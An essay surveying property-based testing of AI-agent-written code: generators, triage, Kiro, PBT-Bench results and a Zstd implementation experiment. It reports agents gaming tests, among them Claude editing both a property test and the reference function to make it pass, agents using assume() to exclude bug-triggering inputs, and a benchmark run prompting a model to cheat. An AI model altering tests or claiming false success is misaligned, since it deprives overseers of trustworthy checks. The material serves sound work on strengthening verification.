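Example tests can leave a requirement undecided, because developers don't have to include an input that depends on it. None of the three original tests of `merge` contains intervals that touch. A random generator will soon produce some, so whoever writes the property must decide whether [0, 1) and [1, 2) should become [0, 2).

Whether a function should join touching intervals depends on its purpose. A calendar that shows when a room is busy should join two back-to-back bookings, but an invoice for those bookings should probably list them separately. The earlier test requires joining, because it asserts `b < c` for neighbouring output intervals. Changing this to `b <= c` permits both answers, so a program could join some touching intervals and leave others apart.

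To require separation, the author must also replace `covered`, which returns the same set for [(0, 1), (1, 2)] as for [(0, 2)]. One solution is to double the endpoints and collect the integers strictly between them:

```python
def inside(xs):
    return {n for a, b in xs for n in range(2 * a + 1, 2 * b)}
```

The separate intervals now give {1, 3} and the joined one gives {1, 2, 3}, so one decision about the requirements has changed both assertions. The author also has to decide whether `merge` may modify the list it receives and how it should handle an empty interval such as [3, 3).

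These decisions take time, but they can expose mistakes in the specification, which no change to the code would fix. Pierce gives the example of Quviq, a testing company that turned the 3,000-page AutoSAR standard for car software into an executable specification. Its tests found more than 200 faults, more than 100 of which were inconsistencies in the standard.

### Generating valid and varied inputs

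Of 30 developers at Jane Street, 17 needed inputs that met some precondition, such as valid postal addresses or well-formed XML. Several called writing generators tedious or a lot of effort, and one named it the biggest annoyance of the method. The developers preferred tools that derive a generator from a data type, but these tools use only the type, not the other rules the data must follow.

Python developers have the same trouble. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 213 Stack Overflow questions about Hypothesis and found that 78 were about generating data, more than on any other topic. Lists, dictionaries and other composite data caused the most questions. The mix of topics did not differ detectably between users with high and low reputations on the site, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be confined to beginners.

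Suppose an agent has written `amount_due(order)` for a web shop. An order has one to five line items, each with a price from 1 to 10,000 cents and a quantity from 1 to 10. It also stores a subtotal, which must match the line items, and a voucher worth no more than the subtotal. The voucher applies only if the subtotal is at least 15,000 cents.

A naive generator draws every field separately and rejects inconsistent orders. The subtotal can be anything up to 500,000 cents, and only one value matches the line items, so uniform draws would produce a consistent order about once in 500,000 attempts. Hypothesis would stop long before that. A simple fix is to calculate the subtotal from the line items, so that the generator has no orders to reject.

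The repaired generator still almost never produces the most interesting case, a subtotal exactly at the voucher threshold. Suppose the agent wrote `>` instead of `>=`, so that a customer who spends exactly 15,000 cents loses the voucher. Among orders with a single line item, seven of the 100,000 combinations of price and quantity give that subtotal. A hundred such orders would include one of them about 0.7% of the time. Hypothesis may find 15,000 in the source code, but it can't use that number as a price because the limit is 10,000, and the test never draws the subtotal directly.

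A better generator aims for the threshold in half of the orders:

```python
line = st.tuples(st.integers(1, 10_000), st.integers(1, 10))

@st.composite
def order(draw):
    if draw(st.booleans()):
        lines = draw(st.lists(line, min_size=1, max_size=5))
    else:
        total = draw(st.sampled_from([14_999, 15_000, 15_001]))
        first = draw(st.integers(5_001, 10_000))
        lines = [(first, 1), (total - first, 1)]
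    subtotal = sum(price * n for price, n in lines)
    voucher = draw(st.integers(0, subtotal))
    return lines, subtotal, voucher
```

About one order in six now has a subtotal of exactly 15,000 cents, so a hundred orders will almost certainly include several. But the developer had to know that the threshold was risky, and writing a good example-based test requires the same knowledge.

Generating only valid inputs can also conflict with generating varied ones. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs test-writing agents to write generators that produce only the inputs the code expects and, ideally, all of them. If they can't do both, the agents should favor valid inputs and accept 90% coverage of the possibilities. This avoids false alarms, but a coding agent's special case could easily be in the missing 10%.

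### Checking what the generator produces

A passing test looks the same whether its generator is good or useless. One Jane Street developer described property tests that missed a bug in published code because the generator never produced the case the developer had in mind. Even so, 11 of the 30 developers admitted that they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Three of them stopped improving a property once it had caught a couple of bugs.

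Among those who did check, eight looked at some generated inputs, seven put deliberate bugs into the code, and two measured which lines the tests ran. Looking at inputs takes the least effort and would reveal a generator that makes only one-line orders. For rarer cases, counting how often they occur is more reliable. The test can call Hypothesis's `event` function with a label such as "at threshold", and pytest will print how often each label occurred if the developer adds `--hypothesis-show-statistics`.

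Some tools automate more of this. Tyche, an extension for the editor VS Code, draws charts of the generated inputs. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a Rust library in which the developer writes one function that decides whether an input is valid and another that measures its variety. The library then checks 10,000 generated inputs by default, along with simplified and altered versions of them. However, Keles found that agents sometimes improved the measure of variety without making the test better at finding bugs.

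### Judging failures

When a property fails, the fault may be in the code, the property, the generator or the requirement. A developer testing the web shop might assert that adding an item never lowers the amount due. An order for 14,900 cents with a 2,000-cent voucher costs 14,900 because the order is below the voucher's threshold. Adding a 100-cent item activates the voucher and lowers the price to 13,000. The code follows the voucher rule, so the developer should drop the property unless the shop doesn't want the rule.

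*Triage*, the work of sorting real bugs from other failures, can cost more than writing the tests. Keles had agents test five open-source systems, including the database DuckDB and a Rust version of common Unix commands. The agents found 80 verified bugs for $330 in model fees, of which $67 went to setting up the tests, $68 to writing up the bugs, and $195 to triage. Keles was evaluating his own library, and model fees are only a rough guide to human effort, but a budget that covers only writing properties is probably too small.

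Large failing inputs make debugging slower. Developers at Jane Street often had to write their own functions to shrink these inputs, and several disliked doing so, partly because a carelessly written function can turn a valid input into an invalid one. Hypothesis shrinks inputs automatically, so its users don't have to write these functions.

### Keeping the tests fast and repeatable

Developers at Jane Street ran property tests alongside their ordinary tests, often after every edit, and gave the property tests between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds. If `amount_due` needed a 20-millisecond database query, testing a hundred orders would take two seconds, and a 50-millisecond limit would allow only two orders.

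To save time, it's usually better to make each call faster, for example by testing the price calculation without the database, than to try fewer inputs, though that is easier. Among the tests studied by de Oliveira and colleagues that set the number of inputs, the most common choice was 10, a tenth of Hypothesis's default. Ten inputs would expose a heuristic that is wrong on 5% of inputs only about 40% of the time, compared with 99.4% for a hundred.

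A test should also give the same result when it repeats an input. Hypothesis runs a test function many times with different inputs, but a typical pytest setup function runs only once for all of them. If the setup creates an empty booking calendar, bookings from one input will still be there for the next, and a failure may disappear when Hypothesis tries the input alone. The test should create a new calendar for each input. Clocks cause similar problems. Goldstein and colleagues cite a report from Dropbox in which timing-dependent tests failed intermittently and their failing sequences were hard to shrink.

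### Code that resists properties

Some requirements are hard to express as a general statement about the output, but developers may still be able to make a weaker statement about part of the behaviour.

**User interfaces** are hard to specify as a whole because much of what matters is their look and feel, but their actions can still have properties. De Oliveira and colleagues describe Kea, an Android testing tool that combines written properties with automatic exploration of the app. In the note-taking app OmniNotes, removing one tag could wrongly affect another. A property requiring the other tags to stay the same would catch this without specifying the screen's design.

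External services are slow, may charge for each call, and can change between runs. A team can replace a payment service with a simulated one and check that sending the same request twice charges the customer once. This tests the team's code but not whether the real service behaves like the simulation. A Jane Street developer dealt with a module's awkward interface by making the module write a log and testing properties of the log. For payments, one such property would be that every charge in the log follows an approval.

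Existing software can also serve as the standard. In a forum thread called *The sad state of property-based testing libraries*, a developer describes writing property tests that ran sequences of database calls against an old MongoDB driver, then requiring a new driver to pass the same tests. This let the team switch drivers with confidence, though the generators took a lot of time.

Outputs judged by taste, such as summaries and page layouts, have the fewest testable properties. A test can check that a summary is shorter than its source and contains no number that the source lacks, or that the boxes in a layout don't overlap. A stub that returns the first sentence of the source would usually pass the summary test, so a person still has to read some of the summaries.

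### Kiro's conversion of requirements into properties

Kiro, an AI code editor from Amazon Web Services, writes properties as part of its normal process. The user describes a feature, and Kiro turns the description into requirements in a fixed form. For a car-sales app, one requirement might be that any car a user marks as a favorite appears in that user's list. According to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, the editor picks out the requirements it can test logically, states them as properties and links each property to its source. Running the tests is optional by default. When one fails, the user can change the code, the test or the requirement.

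Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* shows this for a traffic-light simulator in which at most one direction may be green at a time. Kiro wrote a Hypothesis test and a generator for sequences of signal changes. The post prints three of the generated inputs, and none of them turns a light green, so they could expose a fault only if the simulator turned lights green by itself. A reviewer who saw them should look at more inputs, since three are far too few to show that the generator is flawed.

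A separate feature looks for unclear requirements before Kiro writes any code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives the example of a requirement to "remove the record", which could mean deleting it or hiding it. A language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If a few different meanings dominate, Kiro asks the user to choose between two. The same method could raise the question about touching intervals, but not if the model translated the requirement the same way every time. The user can also let a model choose the answer, but this makes the check much less useful because only the user knows what was intended.

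Kiro's best evidence that its property tests work is an anecdote. In *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, Dakwala describes a chat application that stored access keys under the names of their providers. A round-trip test saved a key and loaded it again. On the 75th input, the provider's name matched the name of a special property of JavaScript objects, and the program returned an empty object instead of the key. Dakwala says attackers could not have exploited the bug, but later changes might have made it dangerous.

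The name came from the testing library's list of troublesome strings. Kiro runs 100 inputs by default. If each input had about a one-in-75 chance of using that name, a default run would miss the bug about a quarter of the time, though a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of that chance.

The Kiro team says it believes property tests find bugs more effectively than example tests, but it supports this with worked examples instead of measurements. It also acknowledges that a property can be too weak and that requirements involving external services may need other tests. There is little independent evidence about Kiro's property-testing feature. *Getting Started with Property-Based Testing in Kiro* (Mamezou Developer Site, 2025) is by a developer who had avoided property testing because it seemed difficult and expensive, and who tried it after Kiro added the feature that November.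 *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) examined Kiro and two similar tools a month before the feature appeared. The interviews at Jane Street are independent of Kiro, but they support property testing in general, not Kiro's way of producing the properties.

### A working order for a team that uses agents

A team should start with functions whose mistakes would do serious harm and whose correct output is easy to state, such as price calculations, parsers, data conversions and rewrites of working code. De Oliveira and colleagues advise newcomers to begin with round trips and with properties about the order of operations, because these tests are short and easier to generate automatically. For agent-written code, a comparison with an old version or a simple model is usually a better start. It takes more lines (a median of 21 in their sample, against eight for tests of the order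 of operations), but a stub can't pass it as easily.

The team should settle the requirements and write the properties before the agent starts coding, so that the code doesn't influence them. An agent can draft the properties, but a person who understands the requirements should approve both the assertions and the generator. Pierce likewise warns against letting AI tools write specifications entirely by themselves. The team should keep the approved tests where the agent can't edit them.

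Next, the team should confirm that the properties reject a few incorrect versions of the function. For a bug fix, one of these can be the unfixed code, as in Kiro. Before writing any code or tests, Kiro shows the user its hypothesis about when the bug occurs and what should happen instead. The new test should then fail on the old code in the predicted way. If it doesn't, the explanation of the bug was wrong.

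While the agent works, it can run a quick version of the property tests with a fixed seed. When it finishes, someone else should run several thousand inputs from a seed the agent has never seen. If that run fails, the team can give the agent the shrunk input, let it repair the code, and check the result with another new seed. Unlike a fixed set of held-out tests, a generator can supply new inputs for every attempt. The team can also run longer tests with new seeds each night.

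The team should keep permanent tests only for real bugs and settled questions about the requirements. Each bug needs one small input, with an expected output that a person has worked out. For the version of `merge` that keeps the wrong endpoint, the test could be `merge([(0, 3), (1, 2)]) == [(0, 3)]`. A test for a settled question could be `merge([(0, 1), (1, 2)]) == [(0, 2)]`. If the property was wrong, the team should correct it before anyone asks the agent to change the code. Otherwise, the agent may break a correct program to make the test pass.

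## When an AI agent writes the properties

Developers spend a lot of time choosing properties, building generators and sorting failures. A coding agent can do all three in minutes for a few dollars in model fees.

An agent that writes the properties also decides what counts as correct, so the tests can miss its mistakes. If an agent's `merge` function wrongly leaves touching intervals separate, the agent will probably write a property that allows this. An agent can also pick properties that almost any program satisfies, such as "merging a second time changes nothing".

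Agents have written properties that found many real bugs in other people's software, but they have done much worse at checking programs they had just written.

### Bugs in published software

Early models were poor at writing properties. According to *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, GPT-4 wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties it could have taken from the documentation of 40 Python functions. GPT-4 didn't run its tests, so it missed simple mistakes. For example, one generator produced time spans with more days than Python's `timedelta` type can hold.

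An agent can run a test and revise it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code a long prompt for finding bugs in Python code. The prompt tells the agent to read a module and the code that calls it, test only properties explicitly claimed in the code, and question every failure before reporting it. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports.

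Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth sending to the maintainers. The model fees came to $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug if the 56% holds for all the reports. The second figure is slightly optimistic, because the 50 came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest. If the other 20% contained no valid bugs, each valid bug cost about $12.40. These figures exclude the reviewers' time. The reviewing was hard, and the reviewers' first judgements agreed only modestly (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reports that Claude gave full marks were more often valid (18 of 21).

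One bug resembles a stub. A function in a library for Amazon's cloud was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk every time. The agent's property was that the chunks should combine to form the original dictionary. In another case, the agent reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intentional because the function also supports an older calendar. Maaz and colleagues reported five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. The Hypothesis team has since turned the prompt into a command that any Claude Code user can run.

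Three of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent test on other software was useful. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues ran almost the same prompt with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs of five kinds. Most take text in their own language, such as database queries or C code, so a generator has to produce valid queries or programs. The agent wrote everything except a small module that runs the program and returns its output, which the team wrote for three of the five kinds in about half an hour each.

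They tested 742 features and filed 180 bug reports.

| Kind of program | Reports | New and confirmed | Already reported by others | Unanswered | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning libraries | 50 | 30 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Engines that serve language models | 66 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 1 |
| Databases | 32 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| System software | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compilers | 14 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
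| Total | 180 | 65 | 44 | 68 | 3 |

Maintainers had fixed 23 of the 65 new bugs by the time of the study. The 44 duplicates are also real bugs. Other people reported them only after the model's training cutoff, so its training data can't have included those reports.

One of the bugs was in cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. In its configuration language, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day starting from Sunday, so a job with that setting should never run on a Monday. The agent read the manual, wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules, and compared the model's output with cronie's on random schedules. For one time window that began on a Sunday, cronie's output also included a run at midnight on Monday.

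The model and the program disagreed because different authors had written them from the same manual. Of the 180 reported bugs, 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it contains some statement of the right answer. The agent took that statement from the documentation for 78% of its tests and from the code for 14%.

The agent's tests did not replace specialised fuzzers. On the two compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. The agent's tests also reached fewer branches than the best fuzzer did, both in the compilers and in PostgreSQL, a database. But the fuzzers check for crashes or, in one case, a single fixed relation between queries, so they would have missed most of the 156 wrong results.

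The tests that an agent writes are much less reliable than the bug reports that survive filtering. Only three of the 180 reports were rejected, but a model had already discarded the failures it considered false, and the researchers had read and reproduced every remaining bug before filing it. When they sampled 30 raw failures from a separate run, only nine were real bugs. The true share of real bugs could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

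### Bugs that agents miss

*PBT-Bench* measures how many bugs an agent misses, which a count of bugs found in real software can't show. It plants 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, grouped into 100 problems. Each bug contradicts the library's documentation but passes its existing tests, and ordinary random inputs rarely trigger it. The agent gets the faulty library and the documentation, but no description of the bugs. A bug counts as found if one of the agent's tests fails on the faulty library and passes once that bug alone is fixed.

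The benchmark uses two prompts. One is open-ended and doesn't mention properties; it asks for a test that fails. The other describes common kinds of property and asks for at least five Hypothesis tests that cover the documented behaviour.

| Model | Bugs found, open-ended prompt | Bugs found, property prompt | Problems with every bug found, property prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 67.0% |
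| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 38.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 21.0% |

The bugs have three levels of difficulty. An input has to meet at most one condition to trigger the easiest bugs and several conditions at once to trigger the middle ones. The hardest bugs appear only across several calls. From easiest to hardest, Opus 4.8 found 88%, 83% and 76% of the bugs, and the other eight models found 66%, 60% and 51% on average.

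These scores probably understate how well agents would find ordinary bugs, because the benchmark's developers dropped or redesigned any problem on which Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 both found every bug on the first attempt. The results also don't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% with the open-ended prompt because it stopped early, not because it lacked skill. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but usually wrote only two tests for each. A shorter prompt that required Hypothesis and asked for tests of the whole specification raised its score to 80.8%. The advice on kinds of property added almost nothing for Opus 4.8, though it helped some weaker models. Someone who asks an agent for "a property test" may therefore get one decent test that leaves most of the requirements unchecked.

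When the property tests missed a bug, the usual cause was the input generator. In 31% of the sampled failures, the agent used `assume` to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, the range of values was too narrow. Even if the agent adds an `assume` only to avoid errors on inputs it thinks are invalid, the test can no longer catch bugs that those inputs would trigger, just as a test of `merge` can't catch merging bugs if it accepts only lists that need no merging.

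Naziri and colleagues show milder cases. One test of PostgreSQL discards every query that the database rejects, so it can't detect when the database rejects a valid one. In another session, the agent found and reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generates the inputs that caused the failure, so a team that kept the test file and ignored the report would miss the bug.

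The benchmark's developers also ran Sonnet 4.6 30 times with a prompt that explicitly told it to cheat, and they found no hardcoded assertions or checks of the library's version. This is encouraging, but the agent had not written the library, so it had no faulty code of its own to protect.

### An agent checking its own program

In September 2026, a programmer tested whether agents write more correct code when told how to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust from its published specification. The programmer tried 26 prompts. One contained no advice about testing, others named a technique or a tool, and one contained only an instruction to make no mistakes. In four more versions, the agent had a *skill*, a file of instructions it could open while working. The programmer ran each of the 30 versions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times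 at very high effort, about 4,800 runs in all. A run succeeded only if the finished program passed every hidden test.

No advice helped much. The prompt without any did well above average and came ninth.

| Advice | Rank out of 30 | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Short skill written for the experiment | 1 | Looked for likely mistakes and wrote somewhat better random tests |
| Property-based testing | 2 | Used proptest, a Rust library, for simple properties |
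| Proptest | 3 | The same |
| None | 9 | Wrote ordinary example tests |
| Metamorphic testing | 11 | Checked sound properties of code that was already right |
| Fuzzing | 15 | Fed the program random bytes |
| Hegel | 22 | Added one to four simple properties after the ordinary tests |
| QuickCheck | 25 | Checked very little, often with a single property |
| Hegel with its official skill | 27 | Added crash checks and easy round trips |
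| Differential testing | 28 | Wrote the same code twice |

The ranks mean little by themselves. "Make no mistakes" came sixth, although the agents that received it behaved just like those without advice. If about half the runs succeed, chance can move a score based on 160 runs by about eight percentage points in either direction. How the agents responded to the advice is more informative.

Differential testing came third from last. In 135 of the 160 runs, the agents did something loosely like differential testing, but none built two complete implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they wrote the same thing twice and put the same mistake in both copies. This is a much weaker comparison than the one with cronie, where the program and the model had different authors. Even the separate programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared mistakes, and two versions written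 by one agent in one conversation are less independent than theirs.

**QuickCheck and fuzzing** tests had poor input generators. In 63 of the 160 QuickCheck runs, the agents checked only one property. Random bytes are almost never valid Zstd data, so the program rejected most inputs immediately and the tests rarely reached the decompression code. Agents told to fuzz had much the same problem. They generated structured inputs in only ten of those 160 runs, and in five of the ten the inputs exposed real bugs.

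**Hegel** made no visible difference to the results either. Its official skill led the agents to write more tests, but these mostly checked that malformed data didn't crash the program or that simple parts came through a round trip unchanged. The skill raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort. People often start with crash checks too, and Antithesis introduces Hegel with the example of a fraction parser that should never crash.

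Metamorphic testing produced some good properties. For example, a Zstd file may contain sections that a decoder must skip, so inserting one shouldn't change the output. But checking this didn't help, because the agents rarely got it wrong.

The agents were quite good at naming the risky parts of the task, but often tested them with inputs that couldn't reveal a mistake. A Zstd decoder has to read some of the data in the opposite order from how the encoder wrote it. One agent named this risk but tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in both directions. Another part of the format splits data into four streams, and several agents tested it with four identical streams, so mixing them up made no difference. The three original tests of `merge` have the same weakness. In all three, whenever two intervals overlap, the one that starts later also ends later, so the honest but buggy version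 passes.

In other runs, many agents misunderstood how the format calculates one number, `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, and replaced the last addition with a bitwise OR. The two formulas agree only when `byte2` is 0 or 128, so a test with the right formula would expose the mistake on about 99% of random inputs. But an agent that has misunderstood the formula will put the same mistake in its test. Some agents even used a constraint solver to prove facts about this calculation and still wrote it incorrectly.

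Property-based testing did best among the named techniques. Agents advised to use it could choose any installed library, and all of them chose proptest. Their properties were mostly dull but found some bugs, and the shrunk inputs sometimes helped to fix them.

The only version that scored higher used a skill that the programmer wrote in about two minutes, though the palindrome still misled one of the agents using it. The skill told the agent to list likely mistakes and alternative readings before coding, and to find inputs on which these would give different results. It also told the agent to use random inputs that get past the first error checks, and to work out risky results again in a fresh conversation. The agents almost never started a fresh conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

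### Why the results differ

Agents did much better on published libraries than on Zstd partly because success was counted differently. A bug hunt succeeds if it finds any bug, and nobody sees the ones it missed, while a single missed mistake was enough to fail a run in the Zstd experiment. *PBT-Bench* reports both measures, and Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs but found all of them in only 62% of the problems. Documentation alone doesn't explain the difference, because Zstd also has a detailed specification.

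The agents in the bug hunts could also spend all their effort on testing, while in the Zstd runs testing was the last part of a long programming task, and the property tests came after the ordinary ones.

The most important difference is probably whether the agent wrote the code it is testing. An agent testing someone else's library is unlikely to repeat the author's error because it reads the documentation afresh, but when it tests its own program, the misreading that caused a bug can also lead it to write a test with the same error.

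Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with example tests. They collected wrong programs that five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for short Python tasks, and discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. They then asked the models to write tests for the remaining programs. They counted a test as detecting a fault only if the wrong program failed it and a correct one passed.

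Models that saw only the task description detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for models that had written the wrong program earlier in the same conversation. Showing the wrong program to a model in a fresh conversation reduced detection just as much, by 9 to 18 percentage points depending on the model. Once a model had seen the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests didn't help. Haiku wrote 7,789 tests when asked to verify them, but the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone found more faults.

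Line coverage was about the same under most conditions, usually above 95%. The tests written from the description often exercised the faulty behaviour less than the others did, but they still detected more faults, presumably because their expected outputs were more often right. A model that has read the code tends to use the code's behaviour as the expected result.

The study used small models, example tests and only faulty programs, so its figures may not apply to property tests written by stronger agents. Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, though Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately picked hard ones. The same method did better with all five models, and the difference persisted when the researchers made the task descriptions vaguer.

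Writing the tests first isn't enough. In the Zstd experiment, agents told to use test-driven development came 24th out of 30. In 67 of the 160 runs, they had failing tests before they wrote much of the program, and agents given no advice never did this. They also wrote about twice as many tests, but more of these used inputs such as four identical streams. The same agent wrote the tests and the program in one conversation, so one misreading could affect both. An agent may also not know which cases will be difficult until it has written the code.

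These results suggest dividing the work between two agents. One should write the assertions in a fresh conversation that contains only the description. The other can then read the code and improve the generator, for example by widening the range of endpoints if `merge` treats long intervals separately, but it should not change the assertions. Nobody has tested this division. Using a different company's model may add little, since Holloway and colleagues found that bias towards a model's own code did not explain the property failures in their experiment.

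### Instructions for the agent

MacIver, the creator of Hypothesis, thinks it is much harder for an agent to fake success with property tests than with example tests. He also says agents can write bad properties, and that he still spends a lot of time correcting Claude. His account is based on informal experience, and he now develops Hegel, but what he describes fits the other evidence.

An agent that can edit a test can pass it more easily by changing the test than by fixing the code. One developer gave Claude a property test that compared an optimized function with the original on random inputs. The test was very good at finding edge cases, but Claude eventually changed both the test and the original function. MacIver replied that Claude would probably have cheated or wrongly claimed success without the property test too. That is plausible, but it doesn't help much if the agent can edit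 the files.

Telling an agent to "use property-based testing" leaves the important decisions to the agent. A prompt for `merge` could be more specific:

```
Read the description of merge. Do not open its code.
1. List every requirement, and every question the description leaves open.
2. For each requirement, name a likely mistake and an input on which
   that mistake would change the output.
3. Write at least one property for each requirement, and check that
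   it rejects the wrong output.
4. List every input that the generator or an assume() excludes, and why.
5. Report every failure, even if you decide that the test was wrong.
```

The second step would rule out the palindrome. For `merge`, it should lead to an input such as [1, 10) and [2, 3), where the interval that starts later ends earlier. The third step asks for the whole specification, which changed the result for Opus 4.8. The fourth covers the two most common reasons that tests in *PBT-Bench* missed a bug, and the fifth would keep the PyTorch failure that disappeared from the final test. The prompt as a whole is untested, and the Zstd agents ignored many of their instructions, so someone should check that the agent followed each step.

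A person still has to answer the open questions from the first step and judge the failures. Before an agent changes code in response to a failure, it should quote the sentence of the description that the code violates. Most of the raw failures that Naziri and colleagues sampled were false alarms, although the share of false alarms should be lower for newly written code, which has more real bugs.
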